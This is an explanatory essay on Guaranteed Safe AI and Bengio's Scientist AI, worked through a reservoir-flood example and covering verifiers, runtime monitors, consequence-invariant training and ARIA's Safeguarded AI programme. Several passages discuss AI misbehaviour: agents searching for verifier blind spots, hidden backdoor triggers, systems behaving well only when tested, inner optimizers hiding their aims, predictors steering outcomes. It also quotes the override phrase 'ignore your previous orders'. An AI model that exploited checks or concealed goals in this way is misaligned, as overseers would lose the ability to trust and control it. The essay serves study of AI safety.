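The design includes a world model, a specification written in terms of that model, and a *verifier*, a procedure that bounds how likely the system is to break the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that the controller never opens the gate more than halfway.

The definition sets three conditions. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges with more computation. The world model must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and should overstate the range of possible effects where feasible.

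For a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$, we can write the guarantee as

$$\Pr_{\pi,\,m}(\text{specification broken}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The subscript $m$ means that the probability is calculated under the model. A verifier often can't calculate this probability exactly, so it may return a range, and the system qualifies only if the whole range is within the limit. If the limit is 0.0001, a system with a range from 0 to 0.00005 qualifies, but one with a range from 0 to 0.0002 doesn't, even if its exact probability is below the limit.

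### A flood limit for the reservoir

Suppose the town requires the chance of a flood to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The planner that weighed a flood loss of 100 against a shortage loss of 20 would hold the water when the chance of heavy rain is 0.1. That one evening's decision would carry a thousand times the flood risk that the town allows for a whole year.

As before, the town floods when the water rises above 10 metres and runs short of water when it falls below 6. The gate can now open partway, so it can bring the reservoir to a chosen level each evening. According to the engineers' model, the probability that the water then rises by more than $x$ metres overnight is $10^{-2x}$, or 1 in 100 for one metre and 1 in 10,000 for two. An AI agent proposes a gate schedule for the year, and the verifier adds up the flood probabilities for the 365 nights. This sum is an upper bound on the probability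 of at least one flood that year.

| Evening level | Flood chance each night | Upper bound for the year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 metres | 1 in 1 million | 3.65 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 6.5 metres | 1 in 10 million | 0.365 in 10,000 | Passes |
| 6 metres | 1 in 100 million | 0.0365 in 10,000 | Passes |

If the agent proposes 7 metres, its schedule fails the check and a *fallback* runs instead. The fallback is a simple rule that the engineers wrote and verified beforehand. It keeps the reservoir at 6 metres, which is very safe from floods but leaves no reserve for a dry spell. If the agent then proposes 6.5 metres, its schedule passes and replaces the fallback.

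### Weaker and stronger versions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. It lists six levels for the world model, eight for the specification and eleven for the verifier. The table groups these levels.

| | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
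| Weak | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges, or written rules that a black-box AI interprets | Tests, including automated searches for failures |
| Intermediate | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones or fully audited by experts | Formal rules for limited properties, rules with learned definitions of human concepts, or AI-written rules that people have audited | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
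| Strong | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Limits on what a finite search has missed, or a sound bound on the chance of failure |
| Strongest | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Everything people might want in every context | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

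The flood limit is a formal rule for a limited property, and the sum over 365 nights is a sound bound. The river model would probably be a causal model that hydrologists had audited. The reservoir could never have the strongest kind of world-model guarantee, because in some possible worlds any amount of water comes down the valley. A design can also use different levels for different parts, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around them.

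The list specifies *causal* models because a model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of an action. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives a driving example, in which a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how safety changes when visibility gets worse. In the reservoir example, a skilled operator opens the gate before storms, so most past floods may have followed an open gate. A model that learned only this correlation would wrongly predict that keeping the gate shut prevents floods.

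### A dam that the model left out

Now suppose the model omits a second dam upstream, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year. A failure would raise the reservoir by 5 metres, to 11.5 metres under the approved schedule, so the real chance of a flood is about 10.4 in 10,000 a year, roughly ten times the limit. The fallback doesn't help, because the water would still reach 11 metres. The verifier's proof is still valid, but only for a river without the second dam.

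The omission violates the definition's third condition, that the model cover everything relevant, but the verifier cannot detect this because it works only from the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore lists the match between the verified model and the real system as one of the factors that determine how good a formal proof is as evidence of safety.

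*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simple calculation of how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for $n$ steps will satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 per night, this comes to about 0.964 over a year. The chance of a flood could then be as high as 3.6%, even if the model assigns floods zero probability. The calculation can support the town's limit only if $\epsilon$ is below about 1 in 3.65 million per night. The engineers therefore need to be as confident in their model as they want to be in the gate.

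### Allowing for ignorance

One response is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. A *conservative over-approximation* includes everything the real system could do, and usually some things it couldn't. If the specification holds for all of these possibilities, it also holds for the real system. In the formal definition, a world model may return a whole set of probability distributions for the next state, and a cautious verifier has to use the worst of them:

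$$\max_{P \in m}\ \Pr_{\pi,\,P}(\text{specification broken}) \le \varepsilon.$$

This is a way of handling *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people can't reasonably express as a single probability. A Bayesian approach instead assigns a probability to each possibility and averages over them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann wants a modelling language that can handle both.

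The two approaches can give different answers about the same dam. Suppose the engineers learn of the upstream dam but don't know its condition. If it is sound, its chance of failing each year is 1 in 100,000, and if it is weak, the chance is 1 in 1,000. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that it's weak gets an average failure chance of about 0.6 in 10,000. Adding the risk from rain at 6.5 metres gives 0.96 in 10,000, which is just under the limit. The 5% may be little more than a guess, but raising it to 6% brings the total to 1.06 in 10,000 and puts the same schedule over the limit.

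The worst-case approach avoids the guess but assumes that the dam is weak. Every schedule that keeps the reservoir above 5 metres then fails the check, and so does the fallback. At 5 metres or below, the town runs short of water. Refusing every schedule isn't safe either, because water keeps flowing into the reservoir. Dalrymple and Skalse's team notes that a controller in use, such as a car's, can't just switch off, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, but the reservoir might not have one.

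Better evidence can reduce refusals. If an inspection shows that the upstream dam's chance of failing is at most 1 in 20,000 a year, the worst-case total at 6.5 metres is 0.865 in 10,000, and the schedule passes. The engineers could also change the specification. Ammann suggests limiting the chance of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The limit would then exclude floods that would have reached the town whatever the controller did. More schedules would pass, but the upstream dam would be just as dangerous to the town.

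The engineers can make pessimistic assumptions about the dam only if somebody has thought of it. They could add an allowance for unknown sources of water, but if it were large enough to cover a dam failure, no useful schedule would pass. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore also recommends a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to the backup when they disagree. A commenter on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks the monitor is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can test some of them while the system runs. But if the first sign of the upstream dam is the flood wave reaching the gauge, the monitor would switch to the backup too late.

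### An agent that nobody has to trust

Guaranteed Safe AI separates the part that proposes actions from the parts that approve them. The guarantee holds if the proposer's output satisfies the specification, however engineers produced the proposer. The proposer can therefore be an end-to-end trained policy that nobody understands. The beliefs that matter for safety are in the world model, which the policy's reward never trains. People can inspect these beliefs before the system acts, so the design separates beliefs from choices by module, training signal and interface. The policy may have beliefs of its own, but the verifier doesn't use them.

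People then have to trust the model, the specification and the verifier. The verifier may be the easiest to trust, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the plan and the proof. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, recommends this arrangement in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, because a trusted program can easily check the proof and reject any plan whose proof fails.

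The model and specification are harder to trust, and a capable proposer puts more strain on both. As with model exploitation, an agent that earns reward for storing water and searches thousands of schedules for one that passes would tend to find the verifier's blind spots. If the model underestimates snowmelt, for example, the agent might learn to fill the reservoir just before a thaw, without any intention to deceive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar warning about specifications. A stand-in for harm that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a strong planner optimises against it. (Choosing what the specification should measure is part of the later question about goals.)

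The verifier could in principle screen any AI system's actions. Some designs use a particular kind of checker, such as the Scientist AI, which can serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's actions will cause harm.

### Why testing might not be enough

Dalrymple, Skalse and their colleagues argue that engineers can't avoid all this effort by testing the controller thoroughly. Tests can reveal failures, but the absence of failures in a test is weak evidence about rare ones. To be 95% confident from experience alone that floods happen less than once in 10,000 years, the town would need about 30,000 years without a flood. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that goes a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is a little generous, since a car that fails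 once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

Conditions can also change after a test. Human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. An attacker could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, or a system could behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

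A model helps because it lets engineers combine evidence about separate parts. Suppose the gate's motor and an emergency spillway each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can test a hundred identical motors at once instead of waiting thousands of years to see both parts fail together. But independence is an assumption about the world, and one storm could cut the motor's power and block the spillway with fallen trees. The argument therefore shows that testing needs a model, but not that anyone can build a good enough model of a complex system.

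### Objections from the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will be able to do this soon for the most serious AI threats. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, which are at best rough approximations of the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out certain bugs in the program, but they didn't cover the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the onboard computer. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails to software. Despite huge investment, self-driving cars still don't come with a proof that they won't crash.

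Dickson also describes the approach as an attempt to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme in this area, replies that the specification can contain probabilities and that the aim is a quantified bound. The reply is right about the definition, and the town's limit of 1 in 10,000 is an example of such a bound. But it doesn't answer much of the objection, because Dickson also says that such numbers are estimates. Nobody has 10,000 years of rainfall records, so the engineers' formula for very rare storms extrapolates from much shorter records. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that theory later reduced the figure to below 0.4%. This is a good argument for models. Dickson would add that bridge engineers use their models to estimate tolerances and don't claim to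 prove that a bridge will stand.

Dickson argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposal concerned narrower questions, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes this narrower idea, but Dickson's criticism does apply to another of its examples, an agent that verifies whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below a set limit.

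Omohundro's main answer is that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This works best when the specification concerns the system itself. Another commenter agrees that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It would be much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the proof would have to include that server and everything else the program might affect.

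*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply seems right to me, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

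The second reply is weaker. A saboteur needs to find only one way to flood the town, but the verifier has to rule out all of them, which might require a better model.

People are especially hard to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. At the reservoir, this might mean assuming that an upstream operator could open another gate at any time. If a chatbot's model includes every way a person might respond to advice, hardly any advice will meet the specification. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The critic also asks what share of economically valuable work AI could do if it were used only where verification is possible. Hatfield-Dodds similarly expects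 that a policy of using AI only to write verified software would be uncompetitive with building generally capable AI.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. One part would build the modelling and proof tools, a second would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams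 had joined the applications part.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. In November 2025, it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities the programme needed would probably soon arrive "by default". Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no team would win the funding.

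ARIA later cancelled a second round of applications in physical systems but let the existing projects finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of offering AI with much less risk than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026, moving the £18 million to the tools and saying that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* also advertised £2.5–3.5 million per team for further work,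 with a deadline at the end of October. The programme is due to end in 2027.

ARIA's first stated reason for the changes concerns who will develop the machine learning, and the others concern what AI companies and governments are likely to do. None is that researchers tried and failed to verify an AI controller for a physical system, so we can't treat the changes as evidence that the approach is infeasible. But the programme has also given up its second round of physical demonstrations, which could have provided evidence that the approach works. Some first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and Ammann's list of possible later applications includes water and wastewater operations.

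Software is much easier to start with, because engineers can describe a program exactly. An earlier American programme produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter, but such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is strong evidence that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is now choosing the model, the assumptions and the specification. Even in software, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

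## A predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a world model that people have written or audited, and nobody has one for most of what an AI system might affect. The Scientist AI is a plan to train a substitute. An engineer could ask it how likely the town is to flood if the gate stays shut, and it would give a probability. Its developers would never reward it for what people do with its answers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

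### From oracles to the Scientist AI

Researchers have long discussed AI systems that only answer questions, which they call *oracles*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of them in 2012. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Containment is hard because people act on an oracle's answers, and the paper explains that an oracle with goals could use those answers to pursue them. Even the goal of long-term accuracy would give it a reason to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose training a system that never acquires goals.

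Their 2025 design has two learned components. One, which they call the world model, generates *theories*, meaning causal explanations of the data written as logical statements. The other, the *inference machine*, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If $D$ is the data and a theory $T$ takes $\ell(T)$ bits to write down, then

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T), \qquad P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T).$$

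The first formula favours theories that are short and fit the data. The second gives the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$.

Suppose two theories explain the town's flood records equally well. Under the first, only heavy rain matters, while under the second, which takes two more bits to write, light rain on melting snow is dangerous too. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Tonight light rain is falling on melting snow, so the first theory gives a flood chance of 0.02 and the second gives 0.3. The weighted average is 0.076. Ordinary training could produce a predictor that uses only the first theory and outputs 0.02, because nothing in the records contradicts that theory.

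Nobody can list every theory, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed training neural networks to sample theories in proportion to their weights. It acknowledged that researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields. It also proposed a quicker first step of fine-tuning an existing language model as a guardrail for other AI systems.

The design had changed by 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an "estimator" that gives probabilities and a "generator" that proposes hypotheses. In the safety paper that followed in July, Bengio and colleagues rename these the *Predictor* and the *Explainer*, and add a *scaffold*, ordinary code that calls them and controls what is released.

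| Job | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing explanations | World model | Explainer |
| Deciding how probable each explanation is | World model | Predictor |
| Answering questions | Inference machine | Predictor, with or without the Explainer's help |
| Deciding what to release | A guardrail, which could be another copy of the system | Scaffold, using the Predictor as a guardrail |

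In the newer design, the Predictor should answer as if it had averaged over all the theories, though no single component holds them. The Explainer writes out the few that bear on a question. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer can safely produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because a neutral Predictor evaluates them. They compare this to checking an untrusted system's proofs. But people can read a proof checker's code, whereas the Predictor would be a large neural network, so the safety case depends heavily on how LawZero trains it.

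### Keeping "A said x" apart from "x is true"

The 2026 pipeline starts by rewriting the training data, because a network that learns to continue human text learns what people would write, including their mistakes, lies and expressions of what they want. This step, called *contextualization*, turns each source into one of two kinds of entry. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proved statement. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Nearly everything people write is treated as a communication act, even the claims in scientific papers.

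Suppose a dam's owner states in an annual report that the dam is sound. The record becomes "the owner's 2025 report stated that the dam is sound", which is true whatever condition the dam is in. The Predictor has to infer the dam's actual condition, which is a *latent variable*, a fact that nobody asking can observe directly.

The difference can be large. Suppose one in five dams of this age is weak, and owners describe 99% of sound dams and 90% of weak dams as sound. Only 2.8% of reports then describe a dam as weak, and a network that imitates reports would do so about as often. But a dam whose owner calls it sound still has an 18.5% chance of being weak, and a good Predictor would give that figure. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. After contextualization, each claim is evidence about the people who make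 it and need not affect what the Predictor infers about the Earth.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but have no finished algorithm. The process must give every record exactly one of the two labels, attach the source and date to communication acts, and treat a record as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as factual. Some cases look awkward, such as gauge readings. A reading that arrives directly from the gauge is a measurement, but an engineer may have typed last century's readings into a spreadsheet, perhaps with errors. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional labeling mistakes, and they recommend checking data quality and withholding more answers where the data are doubtful.

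Factual records will be rare outside science and mathematics, so the Predictor might learn little about what "the dam is sound" means as a statement of fact. To prevent this, whenever the Explainer explains someone's claim, it must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes. Explaining the owner's report that the dam is sound therefore trains the Predictor to assign a probability to that statement. Bengio and colleagues expect the statement to keep its ordinary meaning because one fact about the dam can explain the owner's report, an inspector's letter and a leak downstream.

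That expectation is an assumption, and the design's partial answer to eliciting latent knowledge (getting a system to report what it has learned about unobserved facts) depends on it. When asked after the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio (2025) named the risk that the meanings of such statements would drift.

### Answering, and deciding whether to release the answer

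The Predictor $Q$ takes a question $y$ and a context $x$, and should approximate

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ contextualized records and $P_0$ is the *prior*, the probabilities before seeing them. $P_n$ is the *posterior*, the probabilities after taking the records into account. Developers train the Predictor to minimise a loss $J(Q)$ that is zero only if $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every question. An honest Predictor in this sense can be wrong, because the records may be incomplete or misleading.

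The Predictor can answer at once or use the Explainer. In the second case, the Explainer proposes statements $z$ that bear on the question, the Predictor gives a probability for each, and the system averages:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z).$$

The relevant statements about the upstream dam are that it is weak, with probability 0.185, and that it is sound, with probability 0.815. A weak dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year and a sound one has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the overall chance of failure is 1.93 in 10,000. If the reservoir stands at 6.5 metres each evening, rain adds 0.365 in 10,000, which brings the chance of a flood to about 2.3 in 10,000. The schedule therefore exceeds the town's limit of 1 in 10,000. A system that used the 2.8% from the owners' reports as the probability of a weak dam would get a total of 0.74 in 10,000 and approve the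 schedule.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor whether the release itself could cause harm. People first define a harmful event $H$, such as a flood. The scaffold then compares the log-odds of $H$, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in two cases:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release the answer}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold it}).$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer.

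Such a threshold can block an answer that slightly raises the risk of a rare harm while allowing one that adds much more risk of a likely harm. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of a flood from 1 to 3 in 10,000 has a $\Delta$ of about 1.1, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 30% to 40% has a $\Delta$ of only 0.44, so the scaffold releases it, although it adds 500 times as much risk. The designers could set a much lower threshold for dangerous evenings, but the scaffold would then withhold more answers just when the town needed them. The rule also depends on silence being the cautious choice, which it wasn't for the gatekeeper that refused every schedule. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and a safe default action.

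### Training that ignores consequences

Rewarding a system for accuracy can still give it a reason to change the things it is predicting, as Ring and Orseau showed with their prediction-seeking agent. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that reason. No part of the loss, the update rule or the choice between saved versions may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor based on the effects that releasing its answers has, is predicted to have or ought to have.

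| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Teaching the Predictor what would follow if the gate opened or if it published a certain forecast | Rewarding it for what its published forecasts bring about |
| Choosing between saved versions by their accuracy on the fixed records | Choosing between them by their errors after release |
| Scoring an answer by how well it fits the fixed records | Scoring it by the future errors that a simulation expects it to cause or prevent |
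| Adding later events, as ordinary records, to the data for a new training run | Using those events as feedback in the current run |

The mathematical definition imagines shuffling the future. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability, and let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the rearranged question. Write $K(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one training step turns a Predictor $Q$ into another Predictor $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when, for every such $\sigma$,

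$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q) \quad \text{and} \quad K(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = K(Q \to Q').$$

For example, suppose that under the prior the town is equally likely to choose either of two pump suppliers. A loss that was lower for forecasts leading the town to choose the first supplier would change if $\sigma$ swapped the suppliers, so the definition rules it out.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a quantity that moves one step up or down at a time, such as the reservoir's level. People's reactions to the published forecast make the chance of a rise equal to the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A Predictor could steer the level to five steps above its normal mark by forecasting a likely rise whenever the level is below that point and a likely fall whenever it is above. Swapping up and down turns this into a strategy for reaching five steps below the mark. A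 Predictor that answers the same way after the swap can't favour either target. But it could still steer the level to the normal mark, because the swap leaves that strategy unchanged. The protection therefore works only against aims that some allowed shuffle would change.

The formal requirement applies to the training process, not to every intermediate Predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues say that the property is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. They also leave the exact relationship between the formal definition and the plain-language rule to future work.

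The paper says that outcomes after release should not shape the selection of future Predictors. This rule would constrain the developers as well as their code, and any organisation with users would find it hard to obey. LawZero would break it, for example, by replacing a released Predictor that caused a scandal with one trained differently.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a town publishes a forecast of next week's chance of a water shortage. If the forecast is below 0.5, residents behave normally and the chance is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or more, they fill every bath and bucket, and the chance is 0.98. Either 0.1 or 0.98 would be a correct forecast.

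A system rewarded for its forecast's accuracy after publication would learn to cause the panic, even without any goal concerning water. A forecast of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while a forecast of 0.98 has an expected squared error of about 0.02, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict.

The Scientist AI treats a released prediction as an *intervention*, something that the scaffold sets from outside. If an engineer merely learned that the forecast was high, they might infer that the reservoir was already low. If they set the forecast themselves, it would tell them nothing about the reservoir, although it could still send residents to their taps. The Predictor learns to answer questions about the second case, which researchers write with a "do" operator. A forecast $q$ is consistent if

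$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{publish } q)\big).$$

Each training question gives a value of $q$ and asks what would happen if the town published it. Each question has one right answer under the posterior, for example 0.1 if the town publishes 0.3 and 0.98 if it publishes 0.7. The Predictor therefore does not choose between possible futures, and it receives no training signal from the consequences of a published forecast.

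In this design, the scaffold chooses between 0.1 and 0.98, and it must follow explicit, audited rules. One rule could be to pick the consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm, which here is 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits to the least about the future, which is also 0.1. People can at least read and dispute such a rule, which they couldn't do with a preference hidden in a network.

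Sometimes no forecast is consistent. For example, a forecast of 0.5 or more might lead residents to save water, lowering the chance to 0.1, while a lower forecast would leave it at 0.8. Any published number would then be wrong. The scaffold could choose the forecast with the smallest error, just under 0.5, but it would still be off by about 0.3.

The method requires good answers about forecasts that nobody has published, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is hard to say how far lessons from those situations would apply to a frightened town.

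### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly, and some imperfect Predictors could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with withholding every answer. They prove that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

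To define the two terms, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers set the network's weights at random, before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average over all bands.

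Suppose causing a flood takes ten separate underestimates of danger, and one in a hundred Predictors in a band makes each of them. If the errors are independent, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. Even if training made dangerous Predictors a million times more common, the bound would be $10^{-14}$. Bengio and colleagues also describe a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 misjudged messages each, which yields $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

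The bound depends heavily on this assumption, though. If all ten underestimates result from one error, such as ignoring snowmelt, $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be 1 in 100. With the same $C_{\text{bad}}$, the bound would be 10,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. A Predictor's errors can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, ten of which affect floods, and a Predictor is dangerous only if at least a tenth of the arrow's squared length lies in those ten. If arrows point in every direction equally often, the average share is a hundredth, and the appendix's formula implies that at most about 4 in $10^{32}$ arrows reach a tenth. But errors may be much more common in some directions than in others. If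 errors about floods are especially easy to make, the average share could itself be a tenth, and dangerous Predictors wouldn't be rare. The paper acknowledges that the argument can fail in this way.

Nobody has measured either term for a Scientist AI, and the paper says neither can be computed directly in practice. It proposes training many Predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

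A simpler argument avoids both terms. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. But this argument covers only the end of training, and the bound is supposed to cover every step.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The bound uses the posterior to calculate danger, and the posterior can be wrong about the real river. If no record mentions the upstream dam, the posterior may not reflect the danger either, and a Predictor that ignores the dam will qualify as safe under the theorem. Guaranteed Safe AI has the same weakness if its world model omits the dam. The wider case for accuracy and safety depends on several other assumptions that could fail at the reservoir.

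| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Some theory the system can express is correct, and enough data would reveal it | No instrument ever records the condition of the dam |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to bring about a particular result | The dam's owner fills the archives with favourable reports |
| Future events follow causal rules that past data already reflect | The town installs a gate unlike any in the records |
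| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | "Sound" comes to mean "reported as sound" |
| Answers that each pass the guardrail add little risk together | A hundred mildly reassuring forecasts persuade the town to stop inspecting its flood defences |

The safety argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes mistakes from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries (including instructions hidden in documents), agents built on the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors. Contextualization might help with hidden instructions, because "ignore your previous orders" would reach the Predictor as text quoted from a document. Bengio and colleagues see this as a reason to expect some protection, but they leave the analysis for later.

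The paper also does not define harm. According to the paper, a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. An imperfect definition does less damage here than it would as an agent's goal, because the Predictor is not supposed to optimize anything against it. But an untrusted agent whose plans must pass the guardrail would still have a reason to look for gaps in the definition.

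### Three objections

A strong predictor may contain goal-directed parts. To forecast what a saboteur will do, the Predictor has to work out which actions would serve the saboteur, and that calculation resembles planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. That seems right, but training could produce an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that pursues its own aim and answers accurately most of the time because accuracy serves that aim.

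Their reply is that an inner optimizer can do serious harm only by making the Predictor underestimate danger in a coordinated way. Either the optimizer's reasoning would appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or it would cause errors that the loss penalizes. The paper also requires that questions about harm carry substantial weight in training. These measures would make a hidden aim harder to maintain, but they don't rule it out. The Predictor can answer without the Explainer, and errors confined to a few unusual occasions would add very little to an average loss. The reply therefore depends on dangerous Predictors being rare and on training not selecting for them.

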